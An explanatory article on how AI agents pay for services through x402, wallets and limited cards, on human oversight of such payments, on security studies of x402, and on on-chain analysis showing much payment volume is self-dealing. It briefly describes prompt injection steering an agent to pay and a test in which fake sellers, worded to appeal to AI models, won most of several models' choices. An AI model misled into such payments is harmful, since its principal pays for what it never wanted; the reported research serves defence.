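# AI agents that pay one another: payment systems, test markets and human oversight

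## How an AI agent can hold and spend money

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal it was given. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent used to have to stop and ask its principal to pay for anything it needed to buy. Since 2025, Coinbase, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and others have released systems that let agents pay for data, computing and services themselves, often without a person approving each purchase. Many of these payments are only a few cents, and the seller is often another program.

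Suppose an agent is writing a market report and needs the text of a rival firm's price list. It can buy the page from a company that fetches web pages for other software. Olostep's *Pay-per-use (x402)* lists one page's contents at $0.01, with no subscription, and ScrapeGraphAI charges the same. Under x402, a protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request, the agent's software asks for the page, receives a notice that payment is due, signs a payment of one cent and gets the text. Nobody opens an account with the seller, enters a card number or looks at the price before the agent pays.

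### A wallet or a borrowed card

The cent comes out of a wallet, software that holds the cryptographic keys needed to move digital money. A private key is in effect a long secret number, and the payment network accepts any transfer with a valid signature made with that key, whether a person or a program signed it. In Olostep's sample code, the buyer's program reads the key from its own settings and pays automatically. The sample sets no spending cap, so the only apparent limit is the wallet's balance.

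Several companies now offer wallets with more restraints. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, launched one in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes its caps on each transaction and each session, and automatic screening that blocks high-risk payments. The agent can order a payment but never sees the key. A person opens the wallet with a code sent by email, according to the documentation of Base, the blockchain on which Olostep takes its payments.

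A wallet is custodial when a company holds the keys for its customer. This label is harder to apply to agent wallets. Reppel and Nickerson call Coinbase's wallets non-custodial, but write that the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, inside trusted execution environments (sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read). Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments, splits the key into two shares that must both take part in a signature, and says it cannot move funds without the customer's authorisation. For oversight, the label matters less than who can produce a signature and who can block a payment. Coinbase and Circle both screen transfers, so both can block some of them.

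The principal can instead lend the agent a card or account credential with limits on it. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains how this works in Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe. The agent submits a request saying what it wants to buy, and the principal gets a notification and approves or refuses. If the principal approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card number, which can be restricted to a given amount, currency and merchant. The agent has no access to the real card behind it. Stripe has announced that Meta's personal agent Muse shops this way at businesses that do not already accept Link. Businesses that issue their own cards to agents can control spending more closely by having their software approve or decline every charge as it happens, through a hook described in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*.

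Both cards and cryptocurrency wallets can be set up either to require a person's approval for each purchase or to let the agent pay without it. MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes a wallet in which the agent shows its user the amount and the recipient and pays only after the user agrees. For cards, Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people choose when agents may act without further approval. Visa's arrangement with ChatGPT, announced in June 2026, already lets the user set an approval threshold, spending caps and merchant restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

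### Why a one-cent purchase does not go on a card

The two do differ in cost. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists fees starting at 2.9% plus 30 cents for each successful card charge. The fee on a one-cent sale would be about 30 cents, so Olostep would lose 29 cents on every page. A seller breaks even at roughly 31 cents, and the fee still takes about a third of a one-dollar sale. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that Visa's own US fee schedule also includes a flat 30-cent charge for certain supermarket debit payments, and that card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle.

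Olostep therefore asks for a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency. It accepts only Circle's USDC, which tracks the US dollar. USDC moves on a blockchain, a shared ledger that in the cases discussed here anyone can read, and a payment written there is "on-chain". Each new entry costs a network fee. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 and estimated their total network fees at about $355,583, or 0.26 cents a payment. A second estimate, from a larger sample of transactions, was about 0.10 cents. These fees equal a tenth to a quarter of a one-cent price, which is significant but low enough for the sale to remain viable. In x402, the buyer does not pay the fee directly. A facilitator, the service that checks the signed payment and submits it to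 the blockchain, covers it.

Figures from the trading firm Keyrock, reported by OpenZeppelin (2026), fit this account. Of the payments made between May 2025 and April 2026 that Keyrock attributed to AI agents, 98.6% used USDC and 76% were for less than 30 cents. That attribution is open to some doubt, because *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, concludes that most x402 volume does not come from AI agents.

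The 30-cent floor applies to separate card charges, and there are ways round it. A seller can add up many small purchases and bill them together, but then it needs an account for each buyer. Card companies may also change their prices. When Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 it had in mind payments of fractions of a cent between agents, according to Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*

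Fees were only part of the reason earlier schemes for tiny online payments failed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, attributes much of the failure to buyers tiring of deciding, page after page, whether something was worth a few cents. Cheaper cryptocurrency payments did not solve that problem. Software can make the same decision thousands of times a day at little cost, so the survey suggests that micropayments may finally catch on. But leaving the decision to software also removes the point at which a person looked at the purchase.

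### Three kinds of trade

People use "agentic commerce" to mean several things. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, separates purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight or a subscription, from small, frequent payments between pieces of software. Purchases for a person are much like ordinary online shopping, and cards suit them well enough. The seller is a business run by people, with a name, a refund policy and staff who can answer a complaint.

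Visa's category of software paying software can be split again by type of seller. The seller may be an automated service, such as Olostep's page fetcher, which does one thing at a posted price. It may also be another agent, which acts for its own principal and may itself buy things to do the job. Such a seller is easy to set up. Base tells its users that they can ask their agent, in one sentence, to start charging others $0.01 per request for market data.

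In practice, an automated service and an agent can be hard to tell apart. Olostep also charges five cents to answer a question using an AI that searches and browses the web. Whether the seller is a service or an agent, the buyer sees an address and a price, and the sale leaves the same kind of entry on the ledger. The difference matters because when both buyer and seller are agents, it may be that no person saw either side of the deal, and the money may change hands several more times with nobody watching. So far there is little sign of this happening at scale. Ling and colleagues found payments running one way, from groups of wallets to a few large recipients, without the any-to-any trading they would expect in a marketplace.

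### Recorded, attributed, understood, stopped

Four questions make it possible to compare these systems:

- Does a lasting record of the payment exist, and who can read it?
- Can anyone attribute the payment, that is, establish which person or organisation is responsible for it?
- Can anyone understand what it was for?
- Can anyone stop it in time?

The one-cent purchase easily passes the test of record, because its record is more public than that of most shop purchases. Anyone can look up the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the time, and the address of the facilitator that submitted the payment.

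Ling and colleagues stress that the blockchain does not record who controls a payment. One operator may run hundreds of wallets that look like separate customers, and a wallet company may fund the wallets of many unrelated customers from a single source. The seller may know no more than the public does. Circle describes a demonstration in which an agent creates a wallet, funds it and pays one cent for a risk report without ever registering, and says "Payment is the authentication". Such a payment shows only that somebody paid. Public registers of agents do not fully solve this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a 2026 study of one such register, had to discard some payments because it could not assign them to a particular registered agent.

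The designers of a payment system choose whether payments can be anonymous. If an agent uses a Coinbase wallet, Coinbase has at least the email address that opened it, so a payment may be anonymous to the public but traceable by Coinbase. Other systems require identification first. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* covers the sale of single web pages to AI software, where the buyer must first set up an account, verify its crawler and connect to Stripe. Visa released a new version of its agent wallet in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that the wallet relies on payment credentials to verify the agent.

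The ledger doesn't record why the agent paid. The agent sent the web address it wanted to Olostep's server with its request, and the address never reached the blockchain. Olostep knows which page it fetched but not why the agent wanted it. The agent may have needed the price list for its report, or someone may have steered it there by planting text on another site, a trick called prompt injection. The payment would look the same either way. The reason might be in the agent's own logs, if its principal keeps them. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, says more generally that the accounts establish that a transfer took place, but not why, or which part of the chain from user to agent to service was responsible. It also notes that payment doesn't prove delivery. The ledger entry would be the same if Olostep had returned an empty page.

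A payment is hard to stop when the key is in the agent's own settings, because no person sees the payment before it goes and the network requires only a correct signature. A hosted wallet offers more protection, since the company can refuse a suspicious transfer and the principal can set a cap. But a cap limits only the total, not what the money buys, so a session limit of five dollars still allows 500 one-cent purchases. Zhang and colleagues see a wider weakness in this arrangement. The principal grants authority in advance and withdraws it only after something has gone wrong, and a series of payments that each obey the rules can add up to something the principal would never have agreed to. Getting money back afterwards is even harder, and Visa concedes that there is no settled way to undo a mistake when agents pay agents who pay other agents.

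By contrast, the public can't see a purchase made through Link, but the card belongs to an identifiable customer, the request includes a description of what the agent intends to buy, and a person can refuse it. A public ledger is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. It also has a drawback, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because strangers can infer a firm's suppliers and strategy from its payment history.

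### Permeability is something else

Researchers at Google DeepMind use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines the permeability of such an economy as the extent to which developments inside it can influence the outside economy, and vice versa. If a sandbox economy is permeable, for example, people outside it could lose their savings in a crash among the agents. Permeability is distinct from openness to oversight, which means that a human or an authority can see, attribute, understand and stop what the agents in a market do.

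A market's permeability does not determine whether people can oversee it. Olostep's one-cent sale is highly permeable, because an ordinary company receives a token that tracks the dollar, yet an outsider cannot tell who bought the page or why. If agents traded play money in a closed experiment and nobody kept logs, failures could not spread, but nobody could explain them either. Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability and oversight separately. They expect real-time human oversight to be impossible in many cases, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so they want guardrails in place beforehand, which can make a sandbox less permeable. They also ask for technical and legal mechanisms to make oversight possible, because insulation alone would not provide it.

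## x402: paying inside a web request

Every reply from a web server carries a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page that does not exist. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and for decades almost nobody used it. According to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*, the code dates from 1991 and was meant for websites that might one day charge for access. Card minimums made very small payments impractical, and most sites turned to advertising.

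Coinbase put the code to use in May 2025, when it released x402 as an open standard. A Morningstar analyst quoted in Covering Companies' *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025) saw the project as part of Coinbase's effort to become less "transaction focused". That September, Coinbase and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, announced a foundation to oversee the standard. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, said in April 2026 that it would also host the x402 Foundation.

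The x402 Foundation began operating on 14 July 2026 with 40 members. The Linux Foundation lists Google, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Shopify, Stripe, Circle, Visa, Mastercard and American Express in the top tier. Microsoft is not on the list, although Unchained's *x402 Foundation joins Linux Foundation with backing from Google, Microsoft and Amazon* had named it as a backer. Stripe and Visa also support a rival standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe helped create.

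x402 does not move money itself. Circle's *What is x402?* calls it a negotiation protocol, because it sets out how a server asks for payment and how a buyer responds, and leaves the transfer to another system. The foundation wants it to work with cards as well as stablecoins, but so far nearly all the money has moved in USDC.

### One purchase, step by step

The one-cent page purchase from Olostep goes through six steps:

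1. The agent's software asks Olostep's server for the text of the rival firm's price list. Olostep learns which page the buyer wants and the internet address the request came from.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry gives an amount, a token, a blockchain and the address that should receive the money. The buyer now knows the price, and nobody outside the exchange has learned anything.
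3. The agent's software picks an entry, signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached. Olostep learns the payer's blockchain address. As Polygon's *How it works* notes, the buyer needs no signup or contract.
4. Olostep sends the authorisation and its payment terms to a facilitator, which checks that the signature is genuine and that the wallet holds enough money. The facilitator learns both addresses and the amount. The terms may also identify the item on sale, but the facilitator does not receive the page.
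5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain. The transfer is now public.
6. Olostep sends the page and a receipt. The buyer can read the text, and so can any company that handles unencrypted web traffic for either side.

Some servers swap the last two steps to avoid waiting for the blockchain, delivering the page as soon as the facilitator approves the signature. In either order, the request, the 402 reply and the page stay off-chain.

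### What the buyer signs

The authorisation follows EIP-3009 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 3009), a standard proposed in 2020 for tokens on Ethereum and compatible blockchains such as Base. Normally the holder of a token submits the transfer and pays the network fee in the blockchain's own currency, so an agent would need to hold ether to spend digital dollars. EIP-3009 lets the holder sign a message that someone else submits.

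The message lists the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period during which the authorisation is valid. It also contains a nonce, a number the payer uses only once. The USDC contract, a program on the blockchain that records everyone's balances, checks the signature and the nonce, then moves the money. It rejects any later transfer with the same nonce.

The signature covers the recipient and the amount, so the facilitator cannot send the money elsewhere or take more. Under the principles Coinbase lists for x402, neither the facilitator nor the seller may move funds against the buyer's intentions.

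### Who appears on the ledger

The facilitator submits the transaction from its own address and pays the network fee, so a list of the senders of x402 transactions would be a list of facilitators. The payer and the recipient are recorded in the token transfer inside each transaction.

None of these addresses identifies its operator, the person or company that runs the software and controls the keys. A seller can ask for payment at a new address each time, and even a facilitator's operator can be hard to identify. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found one submitting account that served 195 of the 263 active sellers on Base. They could only infer from shared infrastructure that a single operator ran the service behind it.

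Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 payments as of mid-May 2026, and Coinbase's alone handled about a third. This makes a facilitator an obvious place to block a suspicious payment. But if one facilitator refuses a payment, the seller can go to another, and the version of EIP-3009 that x402 uses lets anyone who holds a signed authorisation submit it.

### Service without payment

Two security studies from 2026 tested whether payment and delivery always occur together. For *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) ran more than 25,000 payment requests on simulated blockchains and on Base's test network, where tokens have no value. They also examined three software kits that sellers use to accept x402. Ling, Chen and colleagues audited Coinbase's official kits in four programming languages and ran tests on live systems, using their own accounts and very small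 sums.

Both studies found that a seller could deliver more than once for the same payment. The blockchain accepts each authorisation only once, but the web server has to keep its own record of what it has delivered, and some servers keep none. On one test endpoint, Li, Wang and Wang received 248 deliveries for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. With Coinbase's production facilitator, Ling, Chen and colleagues got a duplicate delivery in only three of 50 rounds of simultaneous requests, and never more than two deliveries for one payment. The remedy in both studies is to mark a payment as used before delivering anything. In March 2026, developers added a partial fix of this kind for Solana, another blockchain that x402 uses.

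A server that delivers before the payment is final takes a different risk, because a blockchain occasionally reverses a recent transaction. In a simulation by Li, Wang and Wang, up to 5.18% of such deliveries went unpaid, but they had set the chance of a reversal at 5%, so the result largely repeats that assumption. They saw no natural reversals on the test network. They advise waiting for at least three confirmations for items under $1 and twelve for items over $10. The median waits in the simulation were 6 and 25 seconds, respectively.

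Paid pages can also leak through web caches, which store copies of pages to serve them faster. Li, Wang and Wang sent 1,000 unpaid requests with caching on in nginx, a widely used server program, and every request received a page that someone else had paid for. A standard instruction not to store the page reduced that number to zero, but none of the three kits added the instruction automatically.

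The heaviest losses came from sales priced by use. Sellers of AI text often charge by the token, a short piece of text, so nobody knows the price until the answer is complete. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the buyer signs a maximum and the seller collects the actual amount afterwards. Ling, Chen and colleagues tested a live service run by Thirdweb, a blockchain software company, and found that it checked the buyer's allowance without reserving the money. In one test, the service answered all 50 requests but collected payment for only four, leaving 97.8% of the value unpaid. In another, a limit on how fast payments could be settled left 87% unpaid.

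These percentages apply to sums of less than five cents, and the scheme is rare. A registry of x402 sellers listed only 39 items that used it. A seller can protect itself by holding the maximum in escrow before starting work, collecting in instalments as it produces the answer, or refusing new requests when settlement falls behind. Ling, Chen and colleagues built a prototype that combined several defences, including instalments. They report no successful attacks in 500 trials and about 28 milliseconds of added delay. But at least 100 of those trials were ordinary queries, so the result is weaker evidence than 500 attempted attacks would provide.

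Better payment software cannot remove another problem with pricing AI answers. Many models produce hidden working before the visible answer, and the seller pays for both. Suppose an answer costs the seller between C_min and C_max, depending on the hidden work, but the seller sets a price P based only on the visible text. A buyer whose answer costs C_min overpays by a factor of P/C_min, while a buyer who provokes the most hidden work underpays by a factor of C_max/P. The product of these factors is C_max/C_min at any price, so lowering one raises the other. The best compromise makes both equal to the square root of C_max/C_min. If hidden work can make an answer seven times as expensive, even that compromise can overcharge or undercharge a buyer by a factor of about 2.6.

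The result holds for any service priced this way, with or without x402. The size of the effect in practice is less certain, because Ling, Chen and colleagues could not observe the hidden tokens and took their estimates from published research. They suggest charging for expected hidden work or using secure hardware to measure the actual work.

### Payment without service

A buyer can also pay and get nothing. EIP-3009 has one type of transfer that anyone may submit and another that only the recipient may submit. It recommends the restricted type when someone else handles the authorisation, but x402 uses the open type. With the restricted type, a facilitator could not submit payments from its own address, so sellers would have to submit them themselves.

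This choice lets anyone who sees the authorisation on its way to the seller submit it before the facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails, and the seller treats the request as unpaid and refuses to deliver. The signature still fixes the recipient, so the money goes to the seller and the attacker gains nothing directly, but the buyer has paid for a page it never receives. Li, Wang and Wang demonstrated this on a test endpoint with a payment worth a hundredth of a cent in test money, but did not measure how often it would work. They propose naming the chosen facilitator in the signed message and having the contract reject submissions from anyone else.

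The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms a payment, it may report a failure to the seller. The payment can still go through a few seconds later, and the seller then has money that its records do not show.

### A valid payment for the wrong thing

The signed message does not name the item. An authorisation for one page can therefore unlock another page at the same price from the same seller, unless the seller's software checks for this. None of the four official Coinbase kits did so reliably. In a test by Ling, Chen and colleagues, the substitution worked in all 100 rounds. They also surveyed Coinbase's public registry in June 2026 and found sets of same-priced items at 331 of 868 hosts. The seller loses no money, but a buyer might bypass a stock limit or reach something it had no permission to buy.

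This gap also weakens the signature as evidence. It shows that someone with the key agreed to pay Olostep one cent, but not what they thought they were buying. Ling, Chen and colleagues propose adding a hash of the full request to the signed message. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original can check, but that does not reveal the original by itself. An auditor with the buyer's logs could then confirm which request a payment was for, while the public would still see only the fingerprint. x402 also does not include a statement of what the principal allowed the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to provide one.

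An agent may also choose a bad seller. Agents can find x402 services in online catalogues, and Li, Wang and Wang added an invented seller to a copy of one, with a description written to appeal to AI models. Three models (MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) picked it in 69% to 72% of their choices. In a separate test with five realistic fake sellers added to each category, the fakes won 60% of choices overall. Competition made a large difference, with the fakes winning 93% of choices for document generation and between 13% and 20% for cryptocurrency data. Newer models may choose better. Li, Wang and Wang want catalogues to check sellers' descriptions and to limit multiple listings by the same seller. Stronger signatures would not help, because the agent did authorise the payment.

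Neither study shows how often anyone exploits these weaknesses. Ling, Chen and colleagues found no reused nonces in the settlement records, but an extra delivery for the same payment would leave no trace there. They reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li, Wang and Wang also reported theirs to Coinbase.

### Making payment depend on delivery

Both studies mostly assume that the seller intends to deliver. x402 gives the buyer no proof of delivery to use in a dispute with a seller that doesn't. Its standard payments are irreversible, so refunds are up to the seller. Other developers have started to build refund and escrow services on top of x402, and BankofAI's version of the software supports a scheme called auth-capture, named after the card practice of placing a hold on a customer's money before taking it.

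*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing a system in which the seller can collect payment only by handing over the result. The buyer first locks a deposit on the blockchain. Buyer and seller then keep a running balance off-chain and record only the final amounts on the blockchain. The seller runs its service in a trusted execution environment, the type of sealed processor area in which Coinbase keeps wallet keys. A program called a vault runs in another sealed area and acts for the buyer.

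For each request, the seller's sealed program does the work and encrypts the result with a random secret number, t. It sends the vault the encrypted result and a value T = t·G, where G is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly work back from T to t. The program also sends an incomplete payment signature that can only be completed with t. The vault checks this signature and approves the payment. To collect the payment, the seller must either send t to the vault or publish the completed signature on the blockchain, which lets the vault calculate t. Either way, the vault can then decrypt the result.

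This proves that an approved program ran and that its output reached the vault, but not that the output was any good. If Olostep's program correctly fetched an out-of-date price list, the buyer would still pay. The design also relies on the sealed hardware, and Li and colleagues exclude attacks that extract information from such hardware from their analysis.

Their prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second on a single large server, with simulated network delays and a stand-in for the service. They estimated the network cost of 100 purchases at $3.35, compared with $95.02 for x402, but used Ethereum prices for both. On Base, 100 ordinary x402 payments cost about 26 cents, so the saving in dollars would be far smaller.

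A402 also has an optional mode that pools deposits and hides from the public who paid whom. The buyer would be more certain of delivery, but outsiders would lose much of the payment trail that x402 leaves.

*TessPay* (2026) describes another approach, which holds the money in escrow until the seller provides evidence that it did the task, and keeps a tamper-evident record for disputes. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes a design for AI services in which the blockchain releases payment only after checking a mathematical proof that a particular computation took place.

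### The case for leaving identity out

The payer doesn't have to identify itself at any point in this process. Li and colleagues defend payment without identity checks on practical grounds. Banks and card companies expect customers to have a legal identity and set up a relationship before paying. An agent may have no legal identity, may deal with a seller it has never met, and may need to pay for a single request within moments. A blockchain ties money to a cryptographic key, so the agent can pay as soon as it has a key and some funds.

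This is a good argument against checking identity at every one-cent purchase, but a weaker one against ever checking, because an agent usually acts for a person or company that can have a legal identity even if the agent does not. A wallet provider could identify that person or company once, when the wallet is first opened, without slowing any later payment. x402 leaves that decision to wallet companies and sellers. When the project announced x402 version 2, it promised a sign-in feature for wallets, but signing in proves only control of the wallet's key, so a seller could recognise a returning customer without knowing who it was.

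## What the public record of x402 payments shows

The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments in October 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) puts the total at about 138.5 million by the end of September. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts it at about 1,500 in mid-2025.

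The buyer and the seller in a counted payment may be the same person, and the software that paid may be an ordinary script with no AI in it. Such counts therefore don't prove that AI agents have begun to form an economy, though many people read them that way. Because the ledger is public, other researchers could look into both possibilities. Ling and colleagues examined whether buyers and sellers were independent of each other, and Hodge, at TRM Labs, estimated how much of the money AI agents had moved.

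### Finding x402 payments on the ledger

Blockchain transactions are not labeled as x402 payments, because the 402 notice stays off-chain. Other applications use the same type of signed USDC transfer, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* treats the number of these transfers as an upper limit on x402 payments.

Ling and colleagues used a narrower rule, counting a transfer only if the USDC contract had recorded a signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They took the facilitators from lists kept by the data firm Allium and by x402scan, a public index of x402 activity. The lists agreed on 29 of the 30. Over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, they counted 136,708,672 settlements on Base worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. Using a looser rule, they counted another 49.5 million on Solana, worth $9.0 million.

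The rule used to identify x402 payments hardly changes their number but greatly changes their total value. Dropping the facilitator list adds only 3.6 million payments to the Base count but raises the total value to $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever submitted a signed payment gives $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402.

Chainalysis seems to use an even stricter counting rule. Its count had reached only 138.5 million by the end of September, but Ling and colleagues had already found nearly that many by June, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted another 11.6 million in the 30 days to early August.

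### Grouping wallets by who funded them

One operator can control thousands of wallets, so Ling and colleagues grouped wallets into clusters before examining who paid whom. They linked wallets that were first funded by the same source, often in identical amounts. They also linked batches of addresses that shared an unusual ending, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A shared source counted only if nearly all the wallets it funded paid the same recipient. This kept the customers of a large cryptocurrency exchange, for example, from being grouped as a single operator.

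They then traced money from the funder to the paying wallets, from those wallets to the recipient, and from the recipient onwards. This let them sort every payment into one of three tiers:

- **Fictitious:** the payer and the recipient are the same wallet, or both belong to a closed cluster that no money leaves.
- **Internal:** the payer and the recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money leaves it.
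- **Unattributed:** the money reaches a recipient with no known link to the payer.

| Tier | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. These payments make up a fifth of all the payments counted. All three wallets stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November.

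The internal tier depends more on judgement, because unrelated customers of one wallet company may share a funder. For the largest clusters, Ling and colleagues had further evidence, such as money returning to the funder or most of the wallets starting on the same day. If every cluster without such evidence were legitimate, the fictitious and internal tiers would still cover 72% of payments, down from 85%.

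### One cluster in detail

The largest cluster pays a service that advertises under the name lnpay. It accounts for 23% of all x402 payments on Base in the study. The money moved as follows:

1. A funding wallet put in $10,000 of USDC and supplied 337 other wallets with exactly $40 or $50 each.
2. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's receiving address, averaging 1.3 cents. They paid no seller outside the cluster.
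3. The receiving address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funding wallet.

The 337 wallets also received $1.26 million in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another. If the original $10,000 was the only outside money, it circulated within the cluster more than 40 times.

Only $6,917 did not return to the funder, or about a fiftieth of a cent for each of the 31.6 million payments. A leaderboard would count those payments as sales. Facilitators covered the network fees, which would total roughly $82,000 at the study's average rate.

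Ling and colleagues class these payments as internal rather than fictitious because a little money left the cluster. They make no claim about lnpay's intentions and accept that a real business may underlie the transfers. A company might use them to track work for customers who pay in some other way. Even then, the transfers would be that company's bookkeeping rather than millions of purchases by independent buyers.

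### How much of the trade was independent

Ling and colleagues give a range for independent trade because the exact amount cannot be determined from the ledger. The highest figure, $20,258,746, or 46% of the total value, includes everything they could not prove fictitious. Leaving out the internal payments lowers this to $12.8 million. The lowest figure, $187,861, is the amount that unlinked payers sent to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Averaged over the 280 days, the range is about $670 to $72,000 a day.

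The true amount could be smaller than the lower figure, because the same person may control a payer and a seller that have no visible link. It could also be larger, because the figure leaves out sellers that never joined the catalogue, and some of them may have had real customers.

The catalogue had 25,163 listings for Base in June 2026, but they led to only 811 payment addresses, and two of those addresses accounted for 77% of the listings. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received at least one payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues contacted one listed page at each of the 910 web hosts, only 474 returned a working payment request.

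### Stars instead of a marketplace

The one-way payments that Ling and colleagues found form separate stars when drawn as a network, each with a recipient at the centre and its payers around it. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of the payments. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common.

This star shape is not by itself evidence of fakery. An electricity company and its customers would also form a star, as would Olostep and the agents that buy pages from it. But the shape does count against the idea that agents were hiring other agents, which hired others in turn, and very little money passed through such chains.

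Counting individual wallets also overstates the number of buyers. The 112 busiest wallets account for half of the payments on Base, but when Ling and colleagues group wallets by operator, the top three operators account for half.

### A number that costs almost nothing to raise

Someone could reproduce the entire count for only about $355,583 in network fees, which is what Ling and colleagues estimated the original payments cost. Facilitators pay these fees, so an operator that sends money to itself needs only some working capital, which it gets back.

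People also have reasons to inflate the number of x402 payments. x402scan ranks services by how many payments they complete, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite x402 traffic as a sign of their projects' success. Ling and colleagues describe the count as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to push it up.

Changes in the number of payments over time fit this explanation. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By December only 46,791 wallets were active, but they averaged 920 payments each. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and the number of payments per day fell by about 684,000. Some large groups of wallets were shutting down in the same month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. The announcement of x402 version 2 in December had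 no visible effect on the number of payments.

The first surge, in October, did have an outside cause, which was the launch of PING, a token people could create by paying through x402. The buyers may well have been independent, but they were speculating on a token, not buying a service.

### When honest buyers are also bots

Wash trading means trading with oneself, or with a partner, to make a market look busy. On exchanges, investigators look for round-the-clock activity, long runs of identical amounts, and groups of accounts funded from a single source. An honest x402 buyer can show all of these signs, because its software runs day and night, Olostep charges it exactly one cent every time, and a wallet company may fund it from the same account as thousands of other customers.

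Treating short-lived wallets as suspicious doesn't help identify fictitious or internal payments either. Only about 2% of the payers in those two tiers were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. The operators kept their wallets running for weeks or months.

It is normal for wallets to share a funder, so Ling and colleagues relied mainly on whether money reached anyone outside the payer's cluster. A seller has no obvious reason to send its takings back to the wallet that funded its customers.

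They found some further evidence in the timing of payments by measuring how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with zero meaning no change. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services, 0.12 for those in the internal tier and 0.08 for those in the fictitious tier. Activity in the first group seems to follow people's waking hours. This test may become less useful as agents take on longer jobs, because an agent that works through the night will look more like an operator's script.

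Human reviewers face the same difficulty. Seven people reviewed the behaviour of 500 wallets and labelled each one genuine, manufactured or unclear. Models trained on the clear cases flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier as behaving like manufactured ones. Ling and colleagues leave this result out of their main figures because the reviewers may have labelled wallets as manufactured just for acting like machines.

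### How much AI agents moved

Hodge began with a larger set of payments, covering Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Known facilitators had settled about $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions. He removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, which he considered likely commerce.

He then applied two tests for AI agents:

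- The permissive test accepted a payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount.
- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months. The payer had to have bought from more than one seller or have an entry in a public register of agents.

About $1.92 million (7.5%) passed the permissive test, and about $154,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one. Hodge also estimates that agents moved between $5,000 and $11,000 a month during 2026, which is much closer to the strict result.

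Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. Hodge warns that this may miss many real agents. An agent that used Olostep only to fetch pages would pay one cent every time and fail even the permissive test, so the permissive figure isn't a firm upper limit. The agent would pass that test if it also bought Olostep's five-cent answers, but so would a script written to buy several products at different prices.

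### Two separate questions

The two studies measure different things. If a company runs a script that buys a rival's price list from Olostep every morning, Ling and colleagues would want to count that purchase, because money went from one business to another, but Hodge would not, because no agent was involved. If the company instead built an AI agent that bought from the company's own website, the payment would come from an agent but would not be independent trade.

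Hodge's percentages therefore do not apply to the range that Ling and colleagues give. The lower figures, $187,861 and about $154,000, are similar but do not confirm each other, because they cover different blockchains and periods and measure different things.

Hodge's screens also keep some activity that Ling and colleagues exclude. The lnpay cluster had 337 paying wallets, far more than his minimum of ten buyers, and its payments did not come from just one or two of them. The cluster's $415,765 would therefore count as likely commerce unless another part of his method excluded it.

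### $24 million, $3 million or $1.6 million a month

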